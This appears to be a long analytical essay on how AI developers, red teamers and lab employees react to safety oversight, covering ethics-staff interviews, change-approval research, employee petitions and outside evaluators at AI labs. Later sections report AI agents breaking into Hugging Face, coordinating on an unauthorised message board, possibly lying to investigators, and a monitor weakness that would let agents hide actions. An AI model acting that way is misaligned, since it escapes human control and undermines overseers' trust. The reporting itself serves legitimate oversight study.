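For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. The ethics staff generally found product teams agreeable but short of time because of pressure to launch. "No one was antagonistic to it," said one who had worked at a large company. Company leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Product managers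 then decided whether there was time to test for fairness or money to relabel a faulty dataset.

Other teams resisted. Some became defensive, some acknowledged a criticism but said they would not act on it, and some tried to hand all the work back to the ethics staff, who knew the model less well than its developers did. One director "bristled" when the interviewer asked whether he had ever consulted his company's fairness team. He said fairness problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias.

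Only four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without an ethics role, so most of the evidence about developers' motives comes from the people who reviewed their work. Reviewers may mistake honest disagreement for defensiveness. They may also miss some resistance, because "we don't have time" can be a polite way to refuse, especially from a manager who sets the schedule. A company could test whether time is the whole problem by adding two weeks to the schedule for the review and seeing whether the team still objects.

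Ethics staff had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage. Teams were more annoyed by advice that came after they had trained the model and planned a launch date. A theory based on fair treatment explains this well, since late criticism feels like an ambush. But a theory based on losses explains it too, because a team has less finished work to lose at the start.

Some friction came from standards that nobody had defined. Engineers who received a fairness tool asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often got no answer. At a company that made its money from users' attention, an intern did have a defined standard, but he couldn't meet it. He had to prove that the company would lose more money by letting harmful material spread than by slowing it down, and he never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company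 kept reorganising its teams.

Rakova and her colleagues also held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where several groups asked for a veto that other considerations could not override. They wanted it available at many levels, from individual employees to the board. But the participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their preference is weak evidence of what product teams would accept.

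### When a finding means rework

Hostility is easier to find where a review threatens to undo finished work. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming, in which one group attacks a system to find its faults before anyone else does and the developers defend it. Eleven said red teaming began only after the software was complete, when a serious fault could require expensive changes.

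One tester worked for an outside firm examining weather prediction software. His team made the system produce false disaster warnings, and the client's leaders were amused enough to consider using them in a promotion. Then the testers found that they could switch off the sensors that fed the system. The flaw was in the basic design, and the defending (blue) team could not fix it. The leaders were furious and ordered the testers to stop. Another tester said his boss had hinted on the fifth day that the blue team should win, because this would save trouble later.

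The weather case fits a theory based on losses unusually well, because the testers and the client stayed the same while the client stood to lose more from the findings. But the account comes from a tester, and the client might have said that attacking working sensors went beyond what it had agreed to. The order also came from leaders protecting a product, rather than from developers protecting their right to judge their own work.

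The testers' low rank made them easier to ignore. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, so experienced testers at a frontier lab might be harder to ignore.

Some companies accepted testing but kept it narrow. One tester checked only whether a social media company's system would repeat words from a list of banned terms. An engineer at an online retailer said her company did not want to be the worst in the industry on safety but would "aim to be the second least" compliant, because regulators were unlikely to single it out and more safety would make the product less pleasant to use. That decision was about money, so more polite testers probably would not change it.

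### Rules that seem to help only the auditor

Two studies from 2026 asked developers and engineers about their own experience. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a start-up that makes training and support software for industry. Its products were not classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its leaders decided to prepare for the Act's rules anyway. In November 2025, eight of its staff spent 90 minutes discussing 14 requirements from the Act and placed each on a chart of effort against impact.

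The developers liked requirements that helped users or themselves. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, which the team already wanted for tracing errors that customers reported. The developers classed technical documentation and formal risk management as high-effort, low-impact tasks because they thought these mainly served auditors. The workers at Gouldner's gypsum plant similarly saw little value in the fire insurers' no-smoking signs.

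Seven of the eight staff agreed after the discussion that governance competed with product quality for time. The discussion still changed how some of them saw governance, and one now considered it "less like a necessary evil". This is modest evidence, because the staff were assessing a project by a colleague, Jarvers, who was the company's AI governance officer, and because there was no comparison group. An outside researcher helped run the session, which only partly addresses the first problem.

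Before the workshop, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos also set aside the rules on outside verification, such as the assessment that a high-risk product must pass before sale. These were the requirements most likely to provoke a dispute over control. The developers kept control of their decisions and discussed how to carry out the remaining duties. Their good humour therefore shows that a team can accept extra work when it sees the point, but it doesn't show that the team would accept an outsider's veto.

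Alessia Vlasceanu at the University of Manchester interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (University of Manchester, 2026) reports that the engineers could readily name the risks in their systems and the safeguards they wanted, but lacked the authority and time to act and were not rewarded for doing so. They described box-ticking procedures and commercial deadlines, and said that anyone who raised a concern faced professional repercussions.

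These engineers wanted more safety work than their employers allowed, but they also had a reason to blame their employers, since it is more comfortable to say they were unable to do the work than to admit they didn't do it. The university's press release omits the number of interviews, so it is hard to judge how common the complaint is. Vlasceanu's group plans a larger survey.

### Agreeing with a principle

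In spring 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts about labs trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 51 of the 92 experts invited replied, including 25 from AI labs. They rated 50 statements about what labs should do. About 98% agreed that labs should have outsiders audit their models, and the same share supported red teaming and a risk assessment before release.

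In Schuett and colleagues' survey, lab staff averaged 1.54 across all the statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), compared with 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics. This result would be very surprising if lab employees generally opposed oversight. But the researchers chose people for their expertise in AI safety and governance, and probably favoured people they already knew, so product managers facing launch deadlines were unlikely to be included.

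The statements were also abstract, which Schuett and colleagues think increased agreement. An expert could support outside audits while imagining a report that the lab is free to ignore. The researchers did not ask whether the auditor should be able to block a release, how long the lab should wait for an audit, or whether the expert would give up a bonus for one.

Lab staff were less enthusiastic than other experts about some of the measures that would limit their employers most. Their average score for pausing development after finding a dangerous capability was 1.4, compared with 1.9 for the other experts. The average scores for telling a government before releasing a powerful model were 0.5 for lab staff, 1.0 for people in civil society and 1.5 for academics. The theory that people resist oversight because it takes away their power predicts this pattern, but the groups were small and either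 gap could be due to chance. Lab staff were also more supportive than the others of having labs scrutinise one another, which the theory does not predict.

A more useful survey would describe one specific control and vary its strength. Half the staff at a lab could read about an auditor who publishes a report, and the other half about the same auditor with the power to delay a release by a month. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure how much support falls when the auditor can delay a release. Staff have sometimes signed petitions for stronger oversight, which takes more commitment than answering a survey.

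### When a review met a launch date

Reports about four companies describe internal reviews that lost influence in different ways. Google's leaders approved the launch of its chatbot Bard despite reviewers' advice, as the company hurried to respond to ChatGPT. In April 2023, Bloomberg News reported that reviewers had judged Bard not ready because it could cause harm, and that their director had overruled them. The director replied that she had added further risks to their list and sent it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with safeguards and disclaimers. By her account, the reviewers' role was to advise, and the leaders already had the authority to decide. Whether they decided badly depends on how much harm a longer delay would have prevented.

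OpenAI and Microsoft had a stronger arrangement, a joint deployment safety board that had to approve powerful models before release. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some had used an early version. It said the board had not reviewed those tests beforehand but had approved them later. OpenAI said more generally that it was proud of its safety record.

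Both disputes were partly about what counts as a release. Google called Bard an experiment, and Microsoft described its Indian tests as small. A small test is a sensible way to find faults, but the people in it are real users. If developers decide which tests are too small to need approval, they can carry out much of a launch without review. A company could avoid this by setting a user limit in advance, for example by requiring approval before more than 1,000 members of the public can use a model.

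Members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressed to hurry their tests of GPT-4o so that the model could launch in May 2024, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised by Futurism. The company fitted the testing into a single week, and one person said it had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that practice runs had left enough time, but also that the team had agreed, "Let's not do it again."

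A week may well have been enough for testing, since a team that has rehearsed its tests can run them quickly. The party, if the story is true, is more worrying, because reviewers who find a problem after a company has set the date have to ask their colleagues to cancel something. Reviewers who report earlier have the same right to decide, but they will find it much easier to speak up because they only have to advise on a date.

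NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of whether new features might threaten users' privacy or cause other harm. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated issues.

Automating the reviews could improve them if it gave experts more time for hard cases. It could also return much of the decision to the product team, because the automated system relies on the team's description of the feature. A team that underestimates a risk will describe it as small, and the system may never send the feature to a person who would notice the mistake. Human reviewers could measure how often this happens by reassessing a random sample of the features the system passed.

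Most of what the public knows about these four cases came from company insiders who were unhappy with the result, or from documents they passed on. The cases therefore cannot show how often reviews fail, and neither can the inquiries into Boeing and JPMorgan. Internal objections sometimes prevail, as when OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Does outside approval make software safer?

Developers object that approval by people outside the team slows the work without making it safer. They can cite DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a large research programme that surveys software teams about how they release changes and what happens afterwards. Many companies send changes to a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that approves them before they go live. DORA's *streamlining change approval* reports that such outside approval is associated with worse software delivery performance.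 The researchers found no evidence that more formal, external review was associated with fewer failed changes.

*When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, from Team Topologies, reports that companies with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. That figure makes outside approval look worse than it is, because three of DORA's four main measures concern speed. IBM lists the four as how often a team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly the team recovers from failures, and how often changes fail. A company that adds a week of waiting will score worse on some of these even if the wait prevents failures.

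The finding about failures matters more, but surveys of this kind show only correlation. Companies with fragile software have more reason to require approval. Suppose approval reduces the share of changes that fail at these companies from 20% to 15%, while 15% also fail at companies with sounder software and no approval. A survey would find the same failure rate in both groups, even though approval had prevented a quarter of the failures at the fragile companies.

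DORA is now part of Google Cloud, which sells tools for releasing software quickly, and Google also develops AI models that outsiders might want to delay. These interests are a reason to treat the result with care, but not to dismiss it. Nicole Forsgren and her co-authors published a similar finding in their book *Accelerate* before Google bought the programme in December 2018.

British evidence also suggests that many approval boards do little. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, studied about a million software changes. According to High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023), the regulator found that approval boards had passed more than 90% of major changes, and that some firms had not rejected a single change in 2019. But a high approval rate could also be a good sign, if teams prepare more carefully because they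 know a board will review their work.

Some mistakes with a frontier model are harder to undo than mistakes in ordinary software. *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a blog post by Octopus Deploy, which sells release software, argues that failures are inevitable and that teams should prepare to recover quickly. For instance, they can release a change to a few users first and have the system switch to a backup if it breaks. This is good advice for a shopping website. It also works for some faults in AI models, as when OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. But a lab cannot recall a model that the public has already downloaded, or undo a cyberattack that a model has helped someone carry out.

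In an invented example, a shop changes its website every week. One change in ten fails, and each failure costs $5,000 to fix. An approval board that prevented half of the failures would save an average of $250 per change, too little to justify a delay that costs $2,000. In a second invented example, an AI lab is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A review that halved this chance would save an average of $5 million, enough to justify a delay that costs $3 million. If the review removed only a tenth of the risk, it would save an average of $1 million, less than the delay would cost.

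High stakes therefore do not justify a useless review. The DORA findings are reasonable evidence against committees that read a form, hold a meeting and sign. They are weaker evidence against reviewers who run their own tests and can find problems the developers missed, because most change advisory boards do a different job.

DORA (2019) still favours requiring approval, but from peers during development, together with automatic checks that catch problems early. A second person must still agree, which satisfies the common rule that nobody should control a change from start to finish. Freidson's theory suggests that developers would prefer review by a peer, but a teammate who shares the launch date and the bonus has the same reasons as the author to approve a doubtful model.

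A lab could randomly assign minor model updates to either a teammate or a separate safety team for approval. Testers who did not know who had reviewed each update would then check all of them for faults. The results would not settle which arrangement works better for major releases, but they would show whether the time the separate team spent on review reduced faults in minor updates.

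## AI lab employees acting together, for and against oversight

An engineer who dislikes a safety review can complain or leave, but several hundred who threaten to leave together can defeat a board of directors. Staff at AI labs have used this power both to oppose an overseer and to ask for more oversight.

Employees have this power because labs cannot easily replace them. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites an AI technologist's earlier guess that perhaps 100 people knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but around the start of 2025 a standout researcher could still earn $5 million or more a year. According to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026), competition for staff during 2025 drove the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

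Much of this pay comes as shares, which usually vest, meaning that an employee earns them by staying for a set time. Until the company lists on a stock exchange, she can normally sell them only when it arranges a sale. She can lose money if she leaves too early, if she angers the employer that controls the sale, or if the shares fall in value. An overseer who delays a product threatens only the shares' value, but an employee who publicly demands more oversight may risk all three losses.

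### The revolt of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired chief executive Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. About 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts. The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them and match their pay. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

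The staff had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. At that price, an employee who held 0.001% of the company would have had shares worth $860,000, though what each person stood to receive depended on how many shares they held and could sell. Investors would probably not have paid that much for a company whose staff had just left for Microsoft. The sale went ahead early in 2024.

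Employees had other reasons to sign. Some were loyal to Altman or to their colleagues, and many must have feared that years of work would be wasted. The directors had also explained very little, and employees complained in the letter that the board had produced no written evidence for its allegations. Tyler's work on fair procedures predicts that such treatment would anger even people with no shares to sell.

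Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed the letter, even though he knew the board's reasons for dismissing Altman. He had voted for the dismissal and had reportedly compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives, so the board's silence can't explain why he signed. He said publicly that he had never intended to harm OpenAI, which suggests that he feared the company would collapse.

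At least four employees known for their concern about safety appear not to have signed, although one of them, Jan Leike, separately called on the board to resign. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, was later willing to give up his shares, so money did not decide everyone's choice. But we can't learn much from comparing signers with non-signers, because nearly everyone signed. Even if every non-signer had belonged to the half of the staff with the fewest shares, 90% of that half would still have signed. Refusing also became more conspicuous as the list grew.

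The staff resisted oversight of some kind, since they opposed the board after it used its strongest power, dismissing Altman, and they got rid of most of its members. Whether they were resisting safety oversight is debatable, because the reported reasons for the dismissal concerned honesty. According to Transformer, the directors believed that Altman had misled one of them into thinking that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted to remove a third, Helen Toner. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety.

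Still, directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety either. Toner and McCauley later made this connection, saying that "resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". People still dispute whether they were right about Altman. A law firm's investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but the *Washington Post* reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

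The employees never had the right to choose their chief executive, so the board took no decision away from them. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how developers react when a committee takes over their release decisions, but much better evidence of the limits of formal power. The directors could dismiss anyone, but like Crozier's factory managers, they depended on people they could not replace.

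### Former employees with shares to lose

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs, 11 of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the labs to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. The signatories also wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, as Stars and Stripes (2024) reported.

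The employees wanted the labs to stop asking staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company, and to let staff raise concerns with directors, regulators and watchdog groups. They also wanted employees to be able to go public without retaliation if those channels failed. These measures would have given outsiders more information but no power to stop a release.

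William Saunders, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, signed such an agreement when he left so that he could keep the right to sell his shares. He told TIME that by giving an interview he might lose "vested equity worth millions of dollars". Kokotajlo refused to sign, and believed that this would cost him millions. After the news site Vox exposed the agreements in May, OpenAI promised not to take back equity from former employees who criticised it. Kokotajlo's choice is more telling than Saunders's because he expected to lose the money, while Saunders spoke after the risk had shrunk.

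Everyone who signed the letter while still working at OpenAI did so anonymously. This fits Hirschman's view that people speak more freely once they can leave without much loss, though these employees may also have wanted to keep good relations with their colleagues.

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, publicly opposed the letter. He argued that safety work depends on people trusting one another to keep confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". His objection deserves weight, because a safety reviewer can't examine a fault that her colleagues are afraid to mention to her. But the signatories wanted people to try confidential channels before going public, which answers part of his objection. In 2026 Achiam signed a petition for tools to slow AI development, so he supported preparing for a different kind of outside scrutiny.

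The letter had no obvious immediate effect. OpenAI replied that "rigorous debate is crucial" but promised none of the changes. It had already conceded on equity before the letter appeared. In 2025 California passed a law protecting some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, which met part of the demand.

### A petition that employers endorsed

The July 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", was much larger. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later reached 1,386. Employees of several labs published it a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress in automated AI research.

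The AI workers wanted a slowdown to be possible if it became necessary, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories did not defy their employers either. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Yet 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir made on launch day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They may have doubted that their employers' approval would last, or wanted to avoid online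 abuse.

It is hard to say what share of lab staff signed. Jasmine Wang, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, had guessed 8 to 10%, according to thezvi. A count from launch day gives a lower figure. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces Andrew Trask's comparison of the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

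| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | about 4% |

The later signatures explain only part of the gap. If 1,386 people were 9% of frontier lab staff, the labs would employ about 15,400 people, far fewer than the 26,259 that Trask found at three companies. His total presumably includes salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers may be higher. On either estimate, at least nine in ten employees did not sign. Some may have disagreed with the petition, while others may never have seen it or thought it pointless.

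The people who signed held very different views. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the petition, thinks its reference to "emerging risks" is deliberately ambiguous because vaguer wording attracts more signatures. The total therefore measures how many people wanted the option of slowing down, but not when they would use it.

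A petition can also show worried employees that they are not alone. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter calling for limits on military AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, they wrote that the government's pressure on the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A public list of names shows thousands of people at rival companies who agrees with them, much as the surgical residents at Advent learned this in a private room.

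### Leaving two months early

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have begun to vest after six, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasts him with earlier critics, many of them at Google, who had mostly stayed for years and cashed out their stock before leaving.

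Coxon was giving up money, but he still held shares in OpenAI, which could fall if the labs slowed down, so he also had something to lose from his own proposals. In the thread announcing his resignation, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, he wrote that American labs could now more easily agree to limit their pace. He thought preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

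The whistleblower who resigned from Anthropic had not personally seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with rivals, but he argued that competition would lead to this. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Giving up his equity to leave is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does not show that he was right about the danger.

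Coxon's departure at first made those who stayed more outspoken, despite Hirschman's worry about losing the strongest critics. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. Employees at several labs urged their executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards, according to a *New York Times* article republished by The Irish Times. One Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public."

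Two days after the resignation, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help workers act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". If the coalition works as intended, its members will put pressure on their own employers, which goes further than asking a government to prepare for a slowdown.

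Executives responded quickly, at least in words. That week Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Coxon may have hurried them, but he was probably not the only cause. The break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed them, and Altman had been discussing a slowdown with the White House since at least July.

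### What the pressure changed

In October, Curi reported that researchers had gained unusual influence over their companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees said they had helped persuade the company to stop resisting regulation.

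An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that the company's positions depended on what it saw in its own technology. Some of Curi's sources said executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable, so they tried to make the rules as favourable as possible. All three explanations could be true at once. The cancelled donation is the best evidence for the employees' account, because they had objected to that particular group, whereas any company worried about its models or its reputation might support an audit bill.

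A venture capitalist who praises the power of AI staff concedes in the Brookings essay that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, and that executives control the enormous budgets that training requires. He also has an interest in the companies' success. He suggests, among other things, a staff representative on the board and a formal council to advise executives. Either would give employees a say without waiting for a crisis, though it would not be outside oversight.

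By November the disagreement had spread to whether the labs should train and release new models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the labs to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

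OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed some training to improve security and might hold back "even when it costs us". Neither company had announced a general halt by November 24, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), and OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, a week earlier. Anthropic had by then listed on the stock exchange. Its shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the day the report appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, but nobody has shown that the report caused the fall.

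One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the labs. An employee could support it out of fear and still lose very little control, because she would keep working with the models and no outsider would have to approve anything. As Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out, keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". An internal prototype, for example, broke into Hugging Face with help from a released model.

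### Do people with more to lose resist more?

If money alone decided what lab employees did, it would predict some of these episodes much better than others.

| Episode | What an employee guarding her money would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Sign, to save the share sale | About 95% signed |
| Right to warn, 2024 | Keep quiet, to protect her shares | Thirteen people signed |
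| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Sign or not, since no one would slow down yet | A small minority signed |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Wait two months for the shares to start vesting | He left |

Coxon and Kokotajlo clearly valued something more than money. But the public record includes only people who spoke out. If 500 colleagues had the same fears and kept quiet to protect their shares, the public would know only about these two. Their cases therefore show that people with a lot to lose don't always resist oversight, but not whether they resist it more often than others do.

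High pay is also a poor measure of what someone stands to lose. A researcher with $20 million in the bank and two job offers risks little by criticising her employer, while a new colleague with $500,000 in unvested shares and no other offers may risk most of what she has. The famous researchers who pressed for oversight in 2026 could have been freer to speak because they were rich. If so, their conduct would support the theory once we measure what they stood to lose instead of what they were paid.

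Prominent people seem to have signed the July petition at a higher rate than other staff, but the organisers apparently concentrated on them, so the difference may reflect who was invited. Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's chief executive signed the petition himself, and its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. Neither comparison can separate the effect of money from the effect of people's beliefs.

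A slowdown that covers every lab also costs an employee less than one that covers only hers. Suppose she holds $4 million in her company's shares. If her company alone slows down for six months, rivals take its customers and her shares lose 20%, or $800,000. If every lab slows down, her shares lose 5%, or $200,000. If she would pay $300,000 for the extra safety, she will support the general slowdown and oppose the one at her company alone, even if she thinks both would make her equally safe. She may be right to do so, because a lab that slows down alone might only lose its lead to a less careful rival.

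### A veto over one's own project

None of these petitions measured whether signers would let an outsider block their own work, which is different from supporting a government-led slowdown. The research lead with the Friday release could sign "Pacing the Frontier" and fight the committee's veto in the same week without contradicting herself, because the petition might one day slow her competitors too, while the veto would affect only her work.

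One signatory, an OpenAI employee who posts as @viemccoy, was proud to have signed but promised in the same message to resist a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Another, Jason Wolfe, wanted democratic processes to decide the pace of AI and would start with more transparency about training and internal use, which is well short of a veto.

The survey by Schuett and colleagues offers tentative evidence that lab staff may support a control less when it affects their own work more directly. The next time a safety reviewer delays a project at one of these labs, researchers could check whether team members who signed the petition object less than those who did not. All of them would lose the same weeks of work, and the researchers could ask each one privately about shares and bonuses to account for financial differences.

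## AI labs and outside evaluators in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices with about as much access as an employee has. The evaluators could not stop a release, so neither company was giving up a decision. Both still bargained over what evaluators could see and publish, and in November OpenAI agreed to much less than its chief executive had promised.

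### Six days at OpenAI

An inquiry at OpenAI that summer had already shown how much outside evaluators depend on the terms of their access. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI then gave access to two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

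OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions on July 29, the day the first visit began. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The researchers did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI also chose the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13, although agents had used such message boards since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. According to The Decoder, METR thought a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months.

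OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It supplied records of about 285 agents, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in, so the researchers couldn't tell from them what share of the agents took part. The researchers pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the third visit they received 1,196 records, chosen by whether the agent had used the message board, and estimated that they now had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity there. The extra days improved the report, but the researchers got them only because OpenAI chose to offer them.

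They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They also had far more material than three people could read, so they relied on another OpenAI model to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they warned that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. The researchers said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

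The evaluators acknowledged in a footnote that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This had affected their judgement when drafting, editing and redacting, though they stood by their conclusions. Inspectors rarely admit such influence. The admission makes the report more trustworthy because it is candid, but less so because it shows that the pressure affected the wording. Resident bank examiners who needed bankers' goodwill were in a similar position. Paying evaluators from a central fund, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors, would not have removed the pressure here, which came from the risk of losing access. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

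The terms on which METR could publish varied a lot during the year, even with the same company:

- In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies, including OpenAI, gave access to their most capable internal models, and METR could say whether redactions had affected its conclusions.
- In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's whole post about a new model, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of it.
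- From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

The monitoring exercise had the most restrictive terms of the three, but it was useful. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, though the researchers had not checked the fixes. So evaluators can make a company safer without a veto and without telling the public much, as long as the company wants to know what they find.

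### Promises and conditions

On September 12, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent employee-level access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

Six days after the pledge, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each said they expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. According to the announcement, evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, talk directly to staff, and check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments.

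Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Faculty, and that it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

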